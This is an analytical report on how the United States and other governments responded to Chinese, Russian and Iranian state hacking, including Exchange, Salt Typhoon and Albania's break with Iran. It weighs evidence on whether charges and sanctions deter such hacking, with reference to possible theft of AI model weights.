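The United States announced criminal charges on 19 July against three MSS officers and a hacker from the southern Chinese province of Hainan. The White House's *The United States, Joined by Allies and Partners, Attributes Malicious Cyber Activity* (2021) listed the charges among the consequences the government was imposing. Readers could easily have assumed that the four defendants were the Exchange hackers.

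The charges concerned APT40 and covered 2011 to 2018, so the alleged crimes ended more than two years before the Exchange compromise. A grand jury had approved the indictment in May. According to the Justice Department's *Four Chinese Nationals Working with the Ministry of State Security Charged*, the officers had run a front company that hired hackers and linguists with help from local universities. They allegedly stole technology for submersibles and self-driving vehicles, chemical formulas, genetic-sequencing data and research on Ebola. Prosecutors said much of it would have let Chinese companies skip long and expensive research. A state might steal model weights for a similar reason, and Xi had promised to stop this kind of theft in 2015. The four accused lived in China, and the front company had already closed.

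American agencies also published more than 50 techniques that Chinese state hackers used, with advice on how to block them. This may have caused the hackers more work than the charges did. But there were no sanctions or expulsions.

### Why did Russia get sanctions and China none?

Reporters asked why Biden had punished Russia over SolarWinds three months earlier but was not punishing China. The government gave several answers that are hard to reconcile.

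One answer was that China would only respond to many countries acting at once. "No one action can change China's behavior", the official on the press call said, "and neither can just one country acting on its own". The same could be said of Russia, but the United States had acted against it largely alone in April. The Washington Examiner's *White House defends Biden's 'coordinated' response to Chinese government-sponsored hackers* reported another answer, from Biden. He said the investigation was not finished and that, as he understood it, the Chinese government was protecting the hackers rather than doing the hacking itself. His officials had told reporters the evening before that the MSS knowingly used criminal contractors. The ministry had some of them on its payroll.

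A third explanation was trade. In the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki, July 19, 2021* (2021), a reporter pointed out that the United States imported about $435 billion of goods from China and only $16 billion from Russia, and asked whether sanctions would hurt the American economy. Psaki replied that the government was not letting "any economic circumstance or consideration" hold it back.

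An official involved in the discussions told CNN the opposite. He said the United States was "far more entangled with China than we are with Russia" and had much less room for sanctions. He added that the government had done as much as it was willing to do for the time being. Bertrand, Liptak and Fung reported in *Biden administration debating whether and how to sanction China for ransomware attacks* that officials were still debating sanctions. American allies were in a similar position, because Germany, Italy and Japan all had large economic interests in China. In August another official told the Washington Examiner that Biden had held back because the allies did not agree on punishing China.

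The unnamed official is more believable than Psaki because he was explaining a decision that made his own government look weak, while she was defending it. His account also fits what happened in 2015 and 2018. Severity can't explain the different responses to SolarWinds and Exchange. Officials had stressed the breadth of SolarWinds, but Exchange was broader, and its hackers had left thousands of servers open to criminals.

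The two responses differ less than they seem to, though, because so little of the April package was clearly a response to hacking. China escaped only the equivalent of the six company listings, which might not have done much harm to firms that sell mostly to the Chinese state.

Observers disagreed at the time about whether the coalition was worth the delay. Christopher Painter, a former American cyber diplomat, thought getting all of NATO to agree to any text about Chinese hacking was a big achievement. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations told CNN that China would not change its behaviour because of "a stern warning". Later events support Segal's view. In May 2025 Czechia blamed APT31 for hacking its foreign ministry, and the EU, by then willing to note the group's association with the MSS, said that such activity had increased in recent years (European Union's *Cyber* (2025)).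 Hafnium, which Microsoft now calls Silk Typhoon, also remained active. Security researchers have linked it to a December 2024 break-in at the US Treasury, which draws up the sanctions lists.

### An arrest in Milan

The first person to face an American court over Exchange did so five years after the hack. On 3 July 2025, Italian police arrested Xu Zewei, a 33-year-old Chinese man on holiday in Milan, at the request of American prosecutors. The prosecutors then unsealed a nine-count indictment against him and a second man, Zhang Yu.

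Prosecutors allege that Xu worked for Shanghai Powerock, one of many Chinese companies that hack for the government, and took orders from the MSS's Shanghai bureau. In February 2020 he allegedly told an officer there that he had broken into a Texas university's network, and the officer told him to copy the mailboxes of specific scientists working on COVID-19. A year later, according to the indictment, Xu and Zhang used the Exchange flaws against another Texas university and an international law firm. They searched the firm's emails for phrases such as "Chinese sources" and "MSS", apparently to find out who was informing on the ministry.

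If the allegations are true, Biden was wrong to suggest that China had merely sheltered the hackers. Prosecutors allege that officers chose targets and collected reports. They still have to prove this, and they charged only two contractors, not the Shanghai officers.

Italy extradited Xu to Texas on the weekend of 25 April 2026, and he appeared in court the following Monday, according to the Justice Department's *Prolific Chinese State-Sponsored Contract Hacker Extradited from Italy*. He pleaded not guilty. Xu says the Italian police arrested the wrong man, according to Cluley (2026) in *Alleged Silk Typhoon hacker extradited to the United States to face charges*. The charges include three counts of wire fraud, each carrying up to 20 years in prison. Zhang was still at large.

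Xu has already suffered severe consequences, having spent more than nine months in Italian custody before he saw an American judge. The MSS has lost one of its many contractors. It may also have to pay the others a little more, or accept fewer volunteers, if they conclude that they can no longer travel safely to Europe. Brett Leatherman, the head of the FBI's cyber division, said that others who do this work "face the same risk". That risk applies to those who travel, so a state planning something as valuable as a theft of model weights could reduce it by keeping the hackers' passports.

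### Inside the telephone companies

Salt Typhoon's operation was quieter than the Exchange compromise and in some ways more harmful. The hackers got into at least nine American telephone and internet companies, partly through known but unpatched flaws in routers. They copied records of who had called whom and reached the systems the companies use for court-ordered wiretaps. They also listened to the calls of a small number of people in politics, and reportedly broke into the phones of Donald Trump and JD Vance. They got into the network of one state's Army National Guard as well. By August 2025 the FBI had found victims in about 80 countries.

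The Wall Street Journal reported the intrusions in September 2024, and on 13 November the FBI and the government's cyber security agency publicly blamed hackers affiliated with China. The first penalty came 65 days later, on 17 January 2025, three days before Biden left office. The Treasury sanctioned Sichuan Juxinhe Network Technology, a company it accused of direct involvement in Salt Typhoon. It also sanctioned Yin Kecheng, a hacker from Shanghai, for a separate break-in at the Treasury.

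The freeze came quickly compared with the earlier cases, but it was a very light penalty. Sichuan Juxinhe earned its money by hacking for Chinese intelligence, so it had little obvious need of American banks or customers. The freeze may have made it harder for the company to buy foreign equipment or pay for servers abroad, but there is no public estimate of its losses. China denied any part in Salt Typhoon.

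The sanctions do not seem to have interrupted the hacking. Canada's cyber security agency reported that hackers who were probably from Salt Typhoon had taken over three devices at a Canadian telephone company in mid-February 2025, about a month after the Treasury's announcement.

### The sanctions that Trump did not impose

In 2025 Trump's government planned to respond more strongly to Salt Typhoon by sanctioning the MSS itself. On 3 December 2025 the Financial Times reported that the government had halted the plan to protect a trade truce with China, and that it would not introduce major new export controls either. Reuters relayed the story in *Washington pauses punishing Chinese hackers on rare earths deal* (2025) but could not verify it.

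The report is probably true, although it relies on unnamed officials. The Treasury declined to comment when Axios asked about it. Another official did not deny the report, telling Axios that the government wanted mutually beneficial trade with China "without compromising on our national and economic security". Two months later, a separate Reuters investigation found that the government had shelved other measures against China for the same reason.

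Sanctions on the MSS, like those on the GRU, would have done little direct harm to the service itself. The damage would have come through Chinese banks, universities and technology companies that deal with the ministry and also do business in dollars, and the Treasury would have decided how hard to press them. The penalty could therefore have been almost symbolic, but the United States gave it up because it thought even that might end the truce.

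### What rare earths have to do with it

Rare earths are 17 metals that manufacturers need for the strong magnets in electric motors, disk drives and guided missiles. China refines about nine-tenths of the world's supply. In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven of them, and within weeks Ford had to stop work at a Chicago car plant for lack of magnets. In October China announced a much wider licensing system, which would have covered many products that foreign companies make with Chinese rare earths. Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods.

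The two presidents reached a deal in South Korea on 30 October. Trump dropped the new tariff and China postponed the new licences. China could still impose them if it thought the United States had breached the deal, and American officials evidently worried that sanctions over hacking would count as a breach.

In 2015, the threat of sanctions helped persuade Xi to negotiate. By 2025, both governments knew that if the United States blacklisted a few Chinese companies, China could shut down American car factories by withholding rare earths. Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator, said that China's leverage over rare earths "ties the president's hands".

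Matt Pearl of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, defended the pause. He said that earlier governments had also gone easy on China during trade talks, and that this one could still use indictments, visa bans or hacking of its own. Both points are fair, and Xu's extradition shows that prosecutors did carry on during the truce. But Pearl also said it would be unfortunate if the pause became "more than a short-term, tactical decision".

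Axios' *How China is shackling Trump's cyber agenda* went further, saying that Trump's government had yet to respond publicly to Salt Typhoon. That is a little too harsh, because in August 2025 agencies from the United States and a dozen other countries had published a long warning that described the hackers' methods and named Sichuan Juxinhe and two other Chinese companies. But Axios was right that the United States had imposed no penalty since January.

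### The measures that Trump shelved in early 2026

The truce also held up measures that would have made hacking harder. In February 2026 Reuters reported, in a story carried by the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, that the government had put several of them on hold before a visit to Beijing that Trump was planning for April. They included:

- a ban on China Telecom's American operations, and on the American internet business of China Unicom and China Mobile
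- restrictions on selling Chinese equipment to American data centres
- a ban on selling routers made by TP-Link, a California company spun off from a Chinese one
- a ban on Chinese electric trucks and buses

Two of Reuters' sources said these measures were meant to stop China from collecting sensitive data and from placing itself inside systems it might later want to sabotage. None was a punishment for Salt Typhoon. The truce weakened this kind of deterrence, known as deterrence by denial, as well as punishment. Two sources said that after October, the Commerce Department's leaders told the office that polices foreign technology to "focus on Iran and Russia". In January the department removed the office's head.

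The data-centre restrictions matter most for AI because companies keep their model weights in data centres. David Feith, a long-standing critic of Beijing who served in both Trump administrations, warned that Chinese hardware could turn American data centres into "remotely controlled islands of Chinese digital sovereignty". The phrase is colourful, but it describes an ordinary worry that whoever supplies a machine has opportunities to tamper with it. The Commerce Department said it was still using its powers against risky foreign technology. TP-Link said it was an independent American company and posed no threat.

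In November 2025, for reasons unrelated to the truce, the Federal Communications Commission withdrew security rules for telephone companies that it had introduced because of Salt Typhoon. It argued that the rules were based on a misreading of the law and that the companies were already improving their defences.

### Britain and the EU go ahead

On 9 December 2025, six days after the Financial Times reported that America had halted its sanctions, Britain imposed sanctions on two Chinese contractors, i-Soon and Integrity Technology Group. It accused i-Soon of attacking more than 80 government and private computer systems around the world, and Integrity of running a covert network that other hackers used. In March 2026 the EU sanctioned the same two companies and i-Soon's two founders. It had gone less far in 2021, when it would not say that the Chinese state was behind any of the hacking.

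The European sanctions on Integrity and i-Soon were not for the Exchange compromise or Salt Typhoon. The US Treasury had already sanctioned Integrity in January 2025, and American prosecutors had charged eight i-Soon employees that March, so careful foreign banks and suppliers had probably dropped both companies before the Europeans acted.

No reliable public figure exists for what the listings cost the companies, but there are reasons to think it was small. Integrity's shares trade in Shanghai, beyond the reach of British or EU asset freezes, and its business is mostly in China. American prosecutors say that i-Soon charged Chinese security agencies between $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. Those agencies would not drop a contractor because Britain sanctioned it. If anything has damaged i-Soon, it is more likely to be the February 2024 leak, in which somebody published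 its contracts, price lists and staff chats online.

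## What are the hardest responses on record, and why do most governments hold back?

A few governments have gone further than sanctioning contractors. Albania closed Iran's embassy over a cyber attack, the Netherlands expelled a team of Russian officers, and Germany recalled its ambassador from Moscow. In August 2026 the United States sanctioned Iranian hackers as part of an economic campaign during a war. It has also retaliated in secret, and the public learned of some of those operations only through leaks.

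### Albania closes an embassy

On 15 July 2022, hackers attacked the Albanian government's computers, locking and wiping files and taking down public service websites. A group calling itself Homeland Justice claimed responsibility and objected to Albania sheltering the Mujahedin-e-Khalq (MEK), an exiled Iranian opposition group. American investigators later found that Iranian hackers had first entered the network about 14 months earlier.

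Albanian Prime Minister Edi Rama broke off relations with Iran on 7 September, 54 days after the attack, and gave embassy staff 24 hours to leave. He said this extreme step was proportionate to the attack, according to Tirana Times' *Albania breaks off diplomatic relations with Iran, blames Tehran for cyberattack* (2022). No country had cut relations over a cyberattack before, according to the United States Institute of Peace. Iran denied involvement.

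Iran had little left to lose in Albania, which had already expelled its ambassador in 2018 and barely traded with it. The embassy was probably most useful to Iran for watching the MEK's members, most of whom live in a camp near the coast. On 9 September the US Treasury sanctioned Iran's Ministry of Intelligence and Security (MOIS) and its minister, but the ministry had already been under US sanctions for ten years.

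On the same day, hackers attacked the system that Albanian police use to record border crossings, and officials had to take it offline. The FBI judged that the attack was probably retaliation for the accusation and the break in relations. Albania had already used its heaviest diplomatic measure. Rama considered asking NATO to invoke its mutual-defence clause but decided against it.

The attacks have continued. According to Tirana Times' *Albanian Parliament Under Cyberattack Linked to Iran* (2026), Homeland Justice claimed attacks on Albania's parliament in December 2023 and March 2026, the second of which deleted data from some staff accounts. By then Albania had publicly supported American and Israeli strikes on Iran, so the 2026 attack may have had more to do with the war than with the closed embassy.

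### Why the Dutch let four GRU officers go

The Dutch caught the four GRU officers in The Hague in April 2018 but put them on a plane to Moscow instead of prosecuting them. The Alliance for Securing Democracy attributes this to their diplomatic passports. General Onno Eichelsheim, then head of Dutch military intelligence, instead said the operation had been a military matter, not a police one, according to The Star's *Four men believed to have spied on MH 17 caught in hacking* (2018). His explanation is probably better, because a diplomatic passport alone doesn't give its holder immunity in a country where he isn't accredited.

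Russia lost more from the search of the car than from the expulsion. One officer's laptop connected the team to operations in Brazil, Switzerland and Malaysia, according to DW's *Russia tried to hack OPCW, says Netherlands*. The Malaysian operation apparently concerned the investigation into Malaysia Airlines flight MH17, which a Russian missile had shot down over Ukraine in 2014. Publishing the men's names caused further damage. The investigative group Bellingcat looked one of them up in a Russian car database and found that he had registered his car at his unit's address, where the cars of 305 other people were also registered.

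Russian state media said the affair was staged. Despite the exposure, Evgenii Serebriakov, one of the four, went on to lead Unit 74455, the GRU unit behind NotPetya, according to a British sanctions entry reproduced by Lursoft, a Latvian data company.

The arrests in The Hague may have encouraged the GRU unit involved to break into Wi-Fi networks remotely, which would make its officers harder to catch. In 2024 the American security company Volexity reported that hackers from the same unit had got into a Washington organisation's Wi-Fi two years earlier by breaking into a neighbour's computer from abroad and using its wireless connection.

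### Germany's ambassador goes home for a week

On 3 May 2024 Germany blamed the GRU for breaking into email accounts at the Social Democratic Party, which then led the government. The hack had come to light about 16 months earlier. On 6 May Germany recalled its ambassador, Alexander Graf Lambsdorff, from Moscow for a week of consultations.

A government recalls its ambassador to show that a matter is serious, but the embassy stays open and the other country's diplomats don't have to leave. Russia denied the hack and suffered no measurable loss. According to the German government, the same hackers attacked Germany's air traffic control company that August, three months later. Germany did not say so publicly until December 2025, when it summoned the Russian ambassador.

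### Five hackers on a list of nearly sixty

The American sanctions of 24 August 2026 were part of a much harsher set of measures. The United States and Israel had gone to war with Iran in February, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the new measures an "economic D-Day". The US Treasury's *Treasury Launches Unprecedented Campaign Against Iranian Regime on Economic D-Day* lists nearly 60 targets, mostly in oil shipping and the supply of nuclear and missile technology. The Treasury also threatens foreigners who work in five sectors of Iran's economy, including gold, shipping and cryptocurrency.

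Only five of the targets were sanctioned for hacking. The Treasury said they belonged to a group that the MOIS directed, and accused three of them of stealing data from American energy companies, defence contractors and hospitals since late 2023. Prosecutors had charged four of the five on 18 August. Another man, Behzad Mesri, helped to lead the group and seems to have carried on despite earlier Treasury sanctions against him in 2018 and 2019.

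These hackers did have something to lose. *US Sanctions Mabna Institute Hackers for Iranian Cyber-Attacks* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the Treasury published 30 of the group's cryptocurrency addresses, and that TRM Labs, a company that traces such payments, linked about $16.8 million to them, dating back to 2018. That isn't the amount the United States froze. Mesri had already moved hundreds of thousands of dollars to a large exchange, probably to cash out, and the Treasury can't freeze coins that a hacker in Tehran controls himself, only deter exchanges from accepting them.

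The loss fell more on the hackers than on the Iranian state. According to the Treasury, some of them put their own profits ahead of the ministry's work, and two had stolen data from an Iranian telephone company in 2025. Iran may well have suffered badly from the August campaign, but it would have faced nearly all of that campaign even without these five men.

Seven weeks later, on the night of 11 October, hackers took over refrigeration controllers at about 700 French shops and food businesses and raised the temperature, which spoiled tonnes of food and caused at least 15 fires. One supermarket owner thought the cost across France could reach tens of millions of euros, according to The Korea Times' *French officials blame Iran for refrigerator hacks, vow retaliation* (2026).

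France blamed Shahid Kaveh, a hacking unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and named three men. Two of them had been under American sanctions since February 2024, according to The National's *Inside Iran's cyber-hacking operations* (2026). The Revolutionary Guards are separate from the MOIS, so we can't tell from the attack whether the five men sanctioned in August had stopped. But the attack suggests that Iran had not given up cyber attacks on Western countries in response to either the older sanctions or the August campaign. Iran denies responsibility.

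### Retaliation in secret

The United States has responded to Russia or Iran with a cyber operation at least twice. On 6 November 2018, the day of the American midterm elections, the military's Cyber Command cut off internet access at the Internet Research Agency, the St Petersburg company whose employees had posed as American voters. The Washington Post reported the operation the following February, and President Trump confirmed it in an interview in 2020. A Russian news site connected to the company admitted losing some hard drives but called the attack a failure.

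American prosecutors charged the company in February 2018 and the Treasury sanctioned it in March, but it was evidently still working in November. Cyber Command stopped it for a day or so around the midterm elections, a small loss that fell directly on the people responsible.

In June 2019 Iran shot down an American drone, and the United States also blamed it for attacks on oil tankers. Trump called off air strikes at the last moment, and Cyber Command attacked Iranian computers instead. The New York Times later reported that the attack had wiped a database the Revolutionary Guards used to plan attacks on tankers, and that Iran was still trying to recover the data two months later. Iran's telecommunications minister said that no American attack had succeeded. The United States was responding to the loss of the drone and the tanker attacks, so the operation wasn't a penalty for hacking, but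 it shows that covert retaliation can do lasting damage to a security service.

Both operations became public because officials talked to journalists. Others have probably stayed secret, and governments often hint at them. American officials did so after the Sony hack, the 2016 election and SolarWinds. In November 2026 France reserved the right to take further measures against Iran, "whether public or undisclosed", according to Yeni Şafak's *French intelligence blames Iran for supermarket refrigeration cyberattack*. If even one of these hints was true, adding up public sanctions and charges will understate the accused state's losses.

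A secret penalty may discourage the service that suffers it, provided the service works out who did it and why. Other governments can't learn from it if they never hear of it. The GRU, the SVR and Iran's services all kept hacking, so any secret penalties they suffered weren't enough to stop them.

The public record also makes penalties look more likely than they are, because governments say nothing about many of the hacks they discover, and most of those presumably bring no public penalty. A state planning an operation has to include these cases when it estimates its risk.

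### When the United States stood accused

In June 2013 Edward Snowden began leaking documents about American surveillance. The leaks gave foreign governments the spy agency's own papers, which few victims of hacking ever get. They showed that the National Security Agency (NSA) was monitoring the communications of Brazil's president, Dilma Rousseff, and of Petrobras, the state oil company. In September Rousseff postponed a state visit to Washington planned for October, and she did not go until 2015.

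In December 2013 Brazil also chose to buy 36 fighter jets from the Swedish company Saab for about $4.5 billion, passing over Boeing, which many had expected to win. An unnamed Brazilian official told Reuters that the NSA affair had ruined it for the Americans. The Swedish jet was cheaper and Saab had offered to share more of its technology, so Boeing might have lost anyway. But if the official was right, spying on Brazil cost the United States a sale worth more than anything we can confidently say Russia or China lost because of a single hack.

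American technology companies feared much larger losses. In August 2013 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, estimated that foreign customers' distrust could cost American cloud companies $22 billion to $35 billion over three years. The estimate was based on assumptions about market share, and American companies went on to dominate the European market.

Germany reacted more slowly. In October 2013 it learned that the NSA had apparently monitored Chancellor Angela Merkel's mobile phone, and she complained to Obama. Germany did not ask the CIA's station chief in Berlin to leave until July 2014, after police had arrested a German intelligence employee suspected of selling documents to the CIA. The expulsion therefore responded to both affairs. German prosecutors dropped their inquiry into the phone in 2015 because they lacked evidence that would stand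 up in court.

The United States made a limited concession in January 2014, when Obama promised not to monitor the leaders of close allies without a compelling national security reason. He gave up little, since he had other ways to find out what Merkel thought, and he didn't extend the promise to Russia or China.

China has since copied the American practice of naming individual hackers. In April 2025 police in Harbin put three people on a wanted list, saying that they worked for the NSA and had attacked the computer systems of the Asian Winter Games, which the city had hosted in February. The three can no longer travel safely to China, but it's hard to see what else they or the NSA lost, and American indictments may have just as little effect on Chinese officers.

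### Does everyone spy?

James Siebens and Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, argue in *Beyond Denial* (2025) that governments avoid punishing espionage harshly because they don't want to suffer the same penalties for their own spying.

Germany's response to NSA spying shows why governments hold back. The German foreign intelligence service relied on the NSA for information and equipment, and in 2015 it emerged that the service had helped the Americans spy on European targets. Punishing the United States severely would have harmed Germany's own service and invited questions about its work abroad. SolarWinds is a partial exception, since Biden imposed penalties on Russia for what many people considered ordinary spying.

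The explanation works much less well for sabotage. Most governments do not wipe other countries' public records or thaw their food in peacetime, so France and Albania had no such practice to protect. Albania did respond more harshly than any victim of spying. But after NotPetya, the most destructive attack, the United States added only two new officials to its list. Something else must hold governments back in such cases. A theft of model weights would destroy nothing, so it would be closer to spying, where the explanation for restraint is strongest.

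### What the accused can do in return

Albania's experience is the best evidence that the accused state may retaliate. Albania, a small country with weak computer security, took the hardest diplomatic step available, and hackers struck its border police two days later. Russia's response to the expulsions and sanctions of 2021 left the American embassy short of staff. Iran has now threatened France too, saying it would not hesitate to take "necessary and appropriate" measures, according to Xinhua's *Iran rejects France's accusation of involvement in cyberattack* (2026).

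But staying silent may not prevent further attacks either. On 2 November 2026, a week before France accused anybody, hackers attacked supermarket freezers in at least nine other European countries, according to The Standard's *France says Iran behind 'unprecedented' cyberattacks on fridges*. No government has yet said who was responsible. If it was the same unit, France's waiting had not stopped it from attacking again.

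Economic dependence gives the accused another way to retaliate, and the American trade truce with China is the clearest example. Germany's dealings with Russia help test how much dependence matters, because Germany's ended. When the GRU broke into the German parliament's network in 2015, Germany was buying a large share of its gas from Russia. It took five years to issue an arrest warrant for one officer and persuade the EU to sanction him, his commander and their unit. By 2024 Germany had stopped buying Russian pipeline gas and was arming Ukraine, but its response that year was still only to call its ambassador home for a week. Dependence may well have softened the first response, but it can't explain why the second was so mild. By then Germany had used most of its economic penalties over the invasion, so it had little left to threaten.

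### Waiting for proof and for allies

The need to be sure who was responsible doesn't explain much of the delay in these cases, although governments often cite it and many intrusions do take time to attribute. The Dutch waited 174 days after catching their suspects in the act, while France needed only four weeks even though it had to work backwards from tampered refrigerators. Fires and spoiled food in hundreds of shops gave France strong reasons to be quick, and its investigators recognised the methods of a unit they already knew.

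Getting allies to agree on a response can take longer than gathering proof. After the accusation of 9 November, France summoned Iran's ambassador, and prosecutors asked for international arrest warrants. France could take both steps alone, but it also sought EU sanctions, which require unanimous approval. Its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, said that a "very large majority" of members supported him, according to UA.News' *France seeks EU sanctions against Iran over alleged cyberattacks*. Barrot hoped to have the sanctions by mid-December. Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, confirmed on 16 November that the EU was preparing new measures but gave no date or names, according to Infobae's *La Unión Europea prepara nuevas sanciones contra Irán por los ciberataques* (2026).

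Even if every government agrees, any new EU penalties will add to those already in place. The EU put the Revolutionary Guards on its terrorist list in February 2026 over the repression of protests in Iran. Rama acted alone, so he didn't need other governments to agree, but a country acting alone can usually close only its own embassy.

### Protecting the source

Dutch intelligence may also have lost access to Russian hackers because of publicity. In January 2018 the newspaper de Volkskrant and the broadcaster NOS/NTR reported that Dutch officers had broken into the network of the SVR's hackers in 2014. They had also taken over a security camera in the corridor outside the hackers' office and could see who came in. They used this access to warn the United States about Russian hacks as they happened. American officials later boasted to journalists about help from an ally, which angered the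 Dutch, and by the time of the report the access was gone. Nobody outside the services knows whether the boasting ended it.

The car in The Hague was easier to show the press than a camera in an SVR corridor, but the Dutch defence minister, Ank Bijleveld, still said that her government did not normally reveal such operations. France's published case also gave away little. It rested on the attackers' servers, similarities to other intrusions, and traces of Farsi that a careful impostor could have planted. French intelligence may well have had better evidence that it chose to withhold.

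This is a good reason to publish less evidence but a weaker reason to impose a smaller penalty, since a government can expel diplomats or sanction officers without publishing what it knows.

Siebens and Pytlak conclude that deterring cyber attacks depends mainly on political resolve. The United States' restraint towards China supports this conclusion, because it had penalties ready and chose not to use them. Iran fits the conclusion less well. The United States could hardly have shown more resolve than it did in 2026, when it bombed Iran and tried to cut it off from the world's banks. If France is right about the freezers, Iran's hackers attacked anyway, perhaps because their government had little left to lose.

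## Did the penalties change what the accused states did?

Most of the intelligence services in these cases were hacking again within months of the accusation, so the penalties did not stop them. But a service might have attacked less often than it otherwise would have, or spent more on each attempt, and outsiders would have trouble noticing either. Nobody has a reliable count of the hacks, so most research on the question has counted penalties, gathered the opinions of officials or studied selected cases.

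### Counting charges and sanctions

Hinck and Maurer (2020), in *Persistent Enforcement*, examined what the charges had achieved in the 24 American cases they had counted a year earlier. Seven cases concerned China, seven Iran, six Russia, three Syria and one North Korea. Police had arrested only 6% of the 93 people charged. After reviewing the cases country by country, they concluded that charges did not appear to hurt the accused states enough to make them stop. They based this conclusion on continued hacking, and did not try to estimate how much there would have been without the charges.

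The number of indictments depends on what is counted. The Internet Governance Project's *Are indictments in absentia an effective deterrent for cyber attacks* (2019) found 39 American indictments of hackers in absentia since 2014, only 14 of which involved state-backed hackers. Hinck and Maurer's total is higher, probably because they included online propaganda, defendants in custody and some cases in which prosecutors had not openly accused a state.

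Peters counted 35 rounds of American sanctions for hacking up to December 2020. Only 26 of the 300 or so targets seemed to have no connection to a government. Peters found no public assessment of whether the sanctions had worked. In March 2020 a congressional subcommittee asked Steven Mnuchin, then Treasury Secretary, whether they had. He answered that he thought sanctions programmes worked and that the Treasury was sanctioning the right people. A few months earlier, Congress's auditor had reported that government departments studied how sanctions affected particular targets, but not whether sanctions achieved American policy goals.

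Some research on economic sanctions in general finds a meaningful change in the target country's behaviour about 40% of the time. That figure is a poor guide to the effect of penalties for hacking, because sanctions on a country are usually far heavier than a freeze on an officer's bank account. Scholars also disagree about what caused famous successes, such as the end of apartheid in South Africa.

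Officials who work on cyber sanctions are more hopeful. In September 2025 the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London, brought current and former British, American and EU officials together with researchers and company experts. According to the paper RUSI published afterwards, sanctions had constrained Iranian hackers by limiting their access to Western technology and banks, and had made it much harder for North Korea to turn stolen cryptocurrency into usable money. Sanctions on individual Chinese hackers had done little directly, and Russian officers had sometimes won praise at home for appearing on a sanctions list.

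These are informed opinions, but some participants were presumably judging policies they had worked on, and RUSI published their views anonymously and with very few figures. The experts were less impressed by the EU's sanctions, which by then covered 17 people and four organisations. Several had seen little evidence that the sanctions had disrupted anyone's finances, and the EU releases hardly any data on the assets it freezes.

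### Can charges work without an arrest?

*Facing the Faceless Adversaries* (Nguyen, 2022), a dissertation at the University of California, Los Angeles, makes the most developed case that criminal charges can deter hackers whom the United States has little hope of arresting. Criminologists have long argued that offenders fear disgrace as well as prison. Nguyen applies this to hackers, arguing that an indictment publicly brands the hacker a criminal and that some of the disgrace falls on the state behind him.

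How much this matters should depend on what the hacker wants. Someone who hacks to raise his own or his country's standing loses what he was after. Someone who does it for the thrill may decide it is no longer worth the trouble. Someone who hacks to steal money still keeps the money, whatever people call him. Nguyen tested these predictions on cases from China, North Korea, Iran and Russia, drawn from a dataset of charges under the main American law against hacking. The decline in Chinese commercial theft after the 2014 charges fits the theory, and so does North Korea's continued bank robbery.

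Nguyen has to infer motives from behaviour. Two Iranians charged in November 2018 had used ransomware called SamSam against Atlanta and other American cities and organisations. Their attacks stopped after the charges, and Nguyen classes the pair as thrill-seekers. But they had demanded money, so another researcher could reasonably have classed them as thieves, which would make the case count against the theory. Nguyen acknowledges that "causality has not been rigorously proven" by the existing data.

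Nguyen also reports that the charges against APT40 in July 2021 did not deter China, despite the large coalition that joined the accusations that day. In an Iranian case, hackers seeking prestige carried on after the United States charged them. Nguyen blames economic sanctions that came too early and left them with nothing more to fear. In her account, the threat of sanctions deters, but imposing them may remove the deterrent. The officials at RUSI's meeting drew nearly the opposite lesson, that sanctions work best alongside charges, diplomatic protests and technical warnings. China's written promise of 2015 fits Nguyen's view better, because it followed a threat that Obama never carried out, but it is only one case.

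### Nine groups before and after exposure

A direct test would compare how often a group attacked before and after a government named it, and make the same comparison for similar groups that nobody had named. The closest research on public attribution, which Egloff and Smeets discuss in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*, is a Columbia University study of what nine hacking groups did after their operations were disclosed. The Columbia researchers wrote that the disclosures "unequivocally failed" if the aim was to deter similar behaviour. But the groups went quiet for a while, which suggested that exposure had caused them some trouble.

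Exposure alone, without fear of punishment, could explain such a pause. Once defenders know what a group's malware looks like and which servers it uses, the group has to replace them before it can work safely. A security company's report could therefore cause the same delay as a government's accusation.

The security company CrowdStrike also found in a 2019 report that the activities of states whose hackers had faced charges showed "no signs of diminishing", according to OODA Loop, a security news site. Some of these states had promised to restrain their hackers and then expanded their spying. CrowdStrike sells protection against such hackers, so it had a commercial interest in this finding, but the cases in this record mostly support it.

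### What a count of hacks leaves out

All these studies are limited because researchers can count only the intrusions that somebody detects. Suppose a state attempts 100 intrusions a year and its victims detect a fifth of them. The victims' government then accuses the state, imposes sanctions and publishes the hackers' methods. The table gives two invented outcomes.

| | Before the accusation | After, if the hackers cut back | After, if the hackers grow more careful |
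|---|---|---|---|
| Actual intrusions | 100 | 70 | 120 |
| Share detected | 20% | 40% | 10% |
| Detected intrusions | 20 | 28 | 12 |

In the middle column, the penalty worked and the state attempted 30% fewer intrusions, but defenders detected 40% more because they had learned what to look for. In the last column, the penalty failed, but detected intrusions fell by 40%. An analyst relying on the published figures would draw the wrong conclusion in both cases.

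The number of detected intrusions is a good guide to the trend only if the share detected stays roughly constant. A public accusation tends to change that share by prompting defenders to improve their detection and hackers to hide better. FireEye's falling count of Chinese intrusions around 2015 has this weakness because more skilled hackers were taking over the work.

Late discovery also makes it harder to judge whether penalties work. In July 2026 Britain and the EU imposed new sanctions on Russia over its hacking. Soon afterwards the United States and its allies revealed that a Russian group called Laundry Bear had been breaking into Western governments and companies (Kyiv Post, *Russia's Cyber War Against the West*, 2026). Investigators usually need months to uncover such a campaign, so this one probably began before the sanctions and doesn't show whether they worked.

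Governments also choose which hacks to make public, and Kuehn (2023) describes that choice as strategic and dependent on a government's relations with the other state. If governments tend to make accusations after an unusually bad year, the next year will often be quieter anyway, and a researcher who compares the two will wrongly credit the accusation for the difference. If a government stops making accusations during trade talks, the other state will seem to be behaving better even if its behavior hasn't changed.

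When a state imposes several measures at once, it is hard to tell which one caused any change in behaviour. If Russian hacking had fallen after April 2021, nobody could have said whether the SVR was reacting to the expulsions, the sanctions on companies, the debt ban or the publication of its methods.

Operations that a state calls off are the hardest to count. If a Russian officer proposes a hack and his superior rejects it as too risky, the intended victim never finds out. The public record consists almost entirely of operations that went ahead, and therefore of occasions when deterrence failed. It would look much the same whether penalties had prevented no other operations or hundreds of them. Defectors, intercepted messages or captured files might show how many were prevented, but governments rarely publish that kind of intelligence.

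### From stopping to merely slowing down

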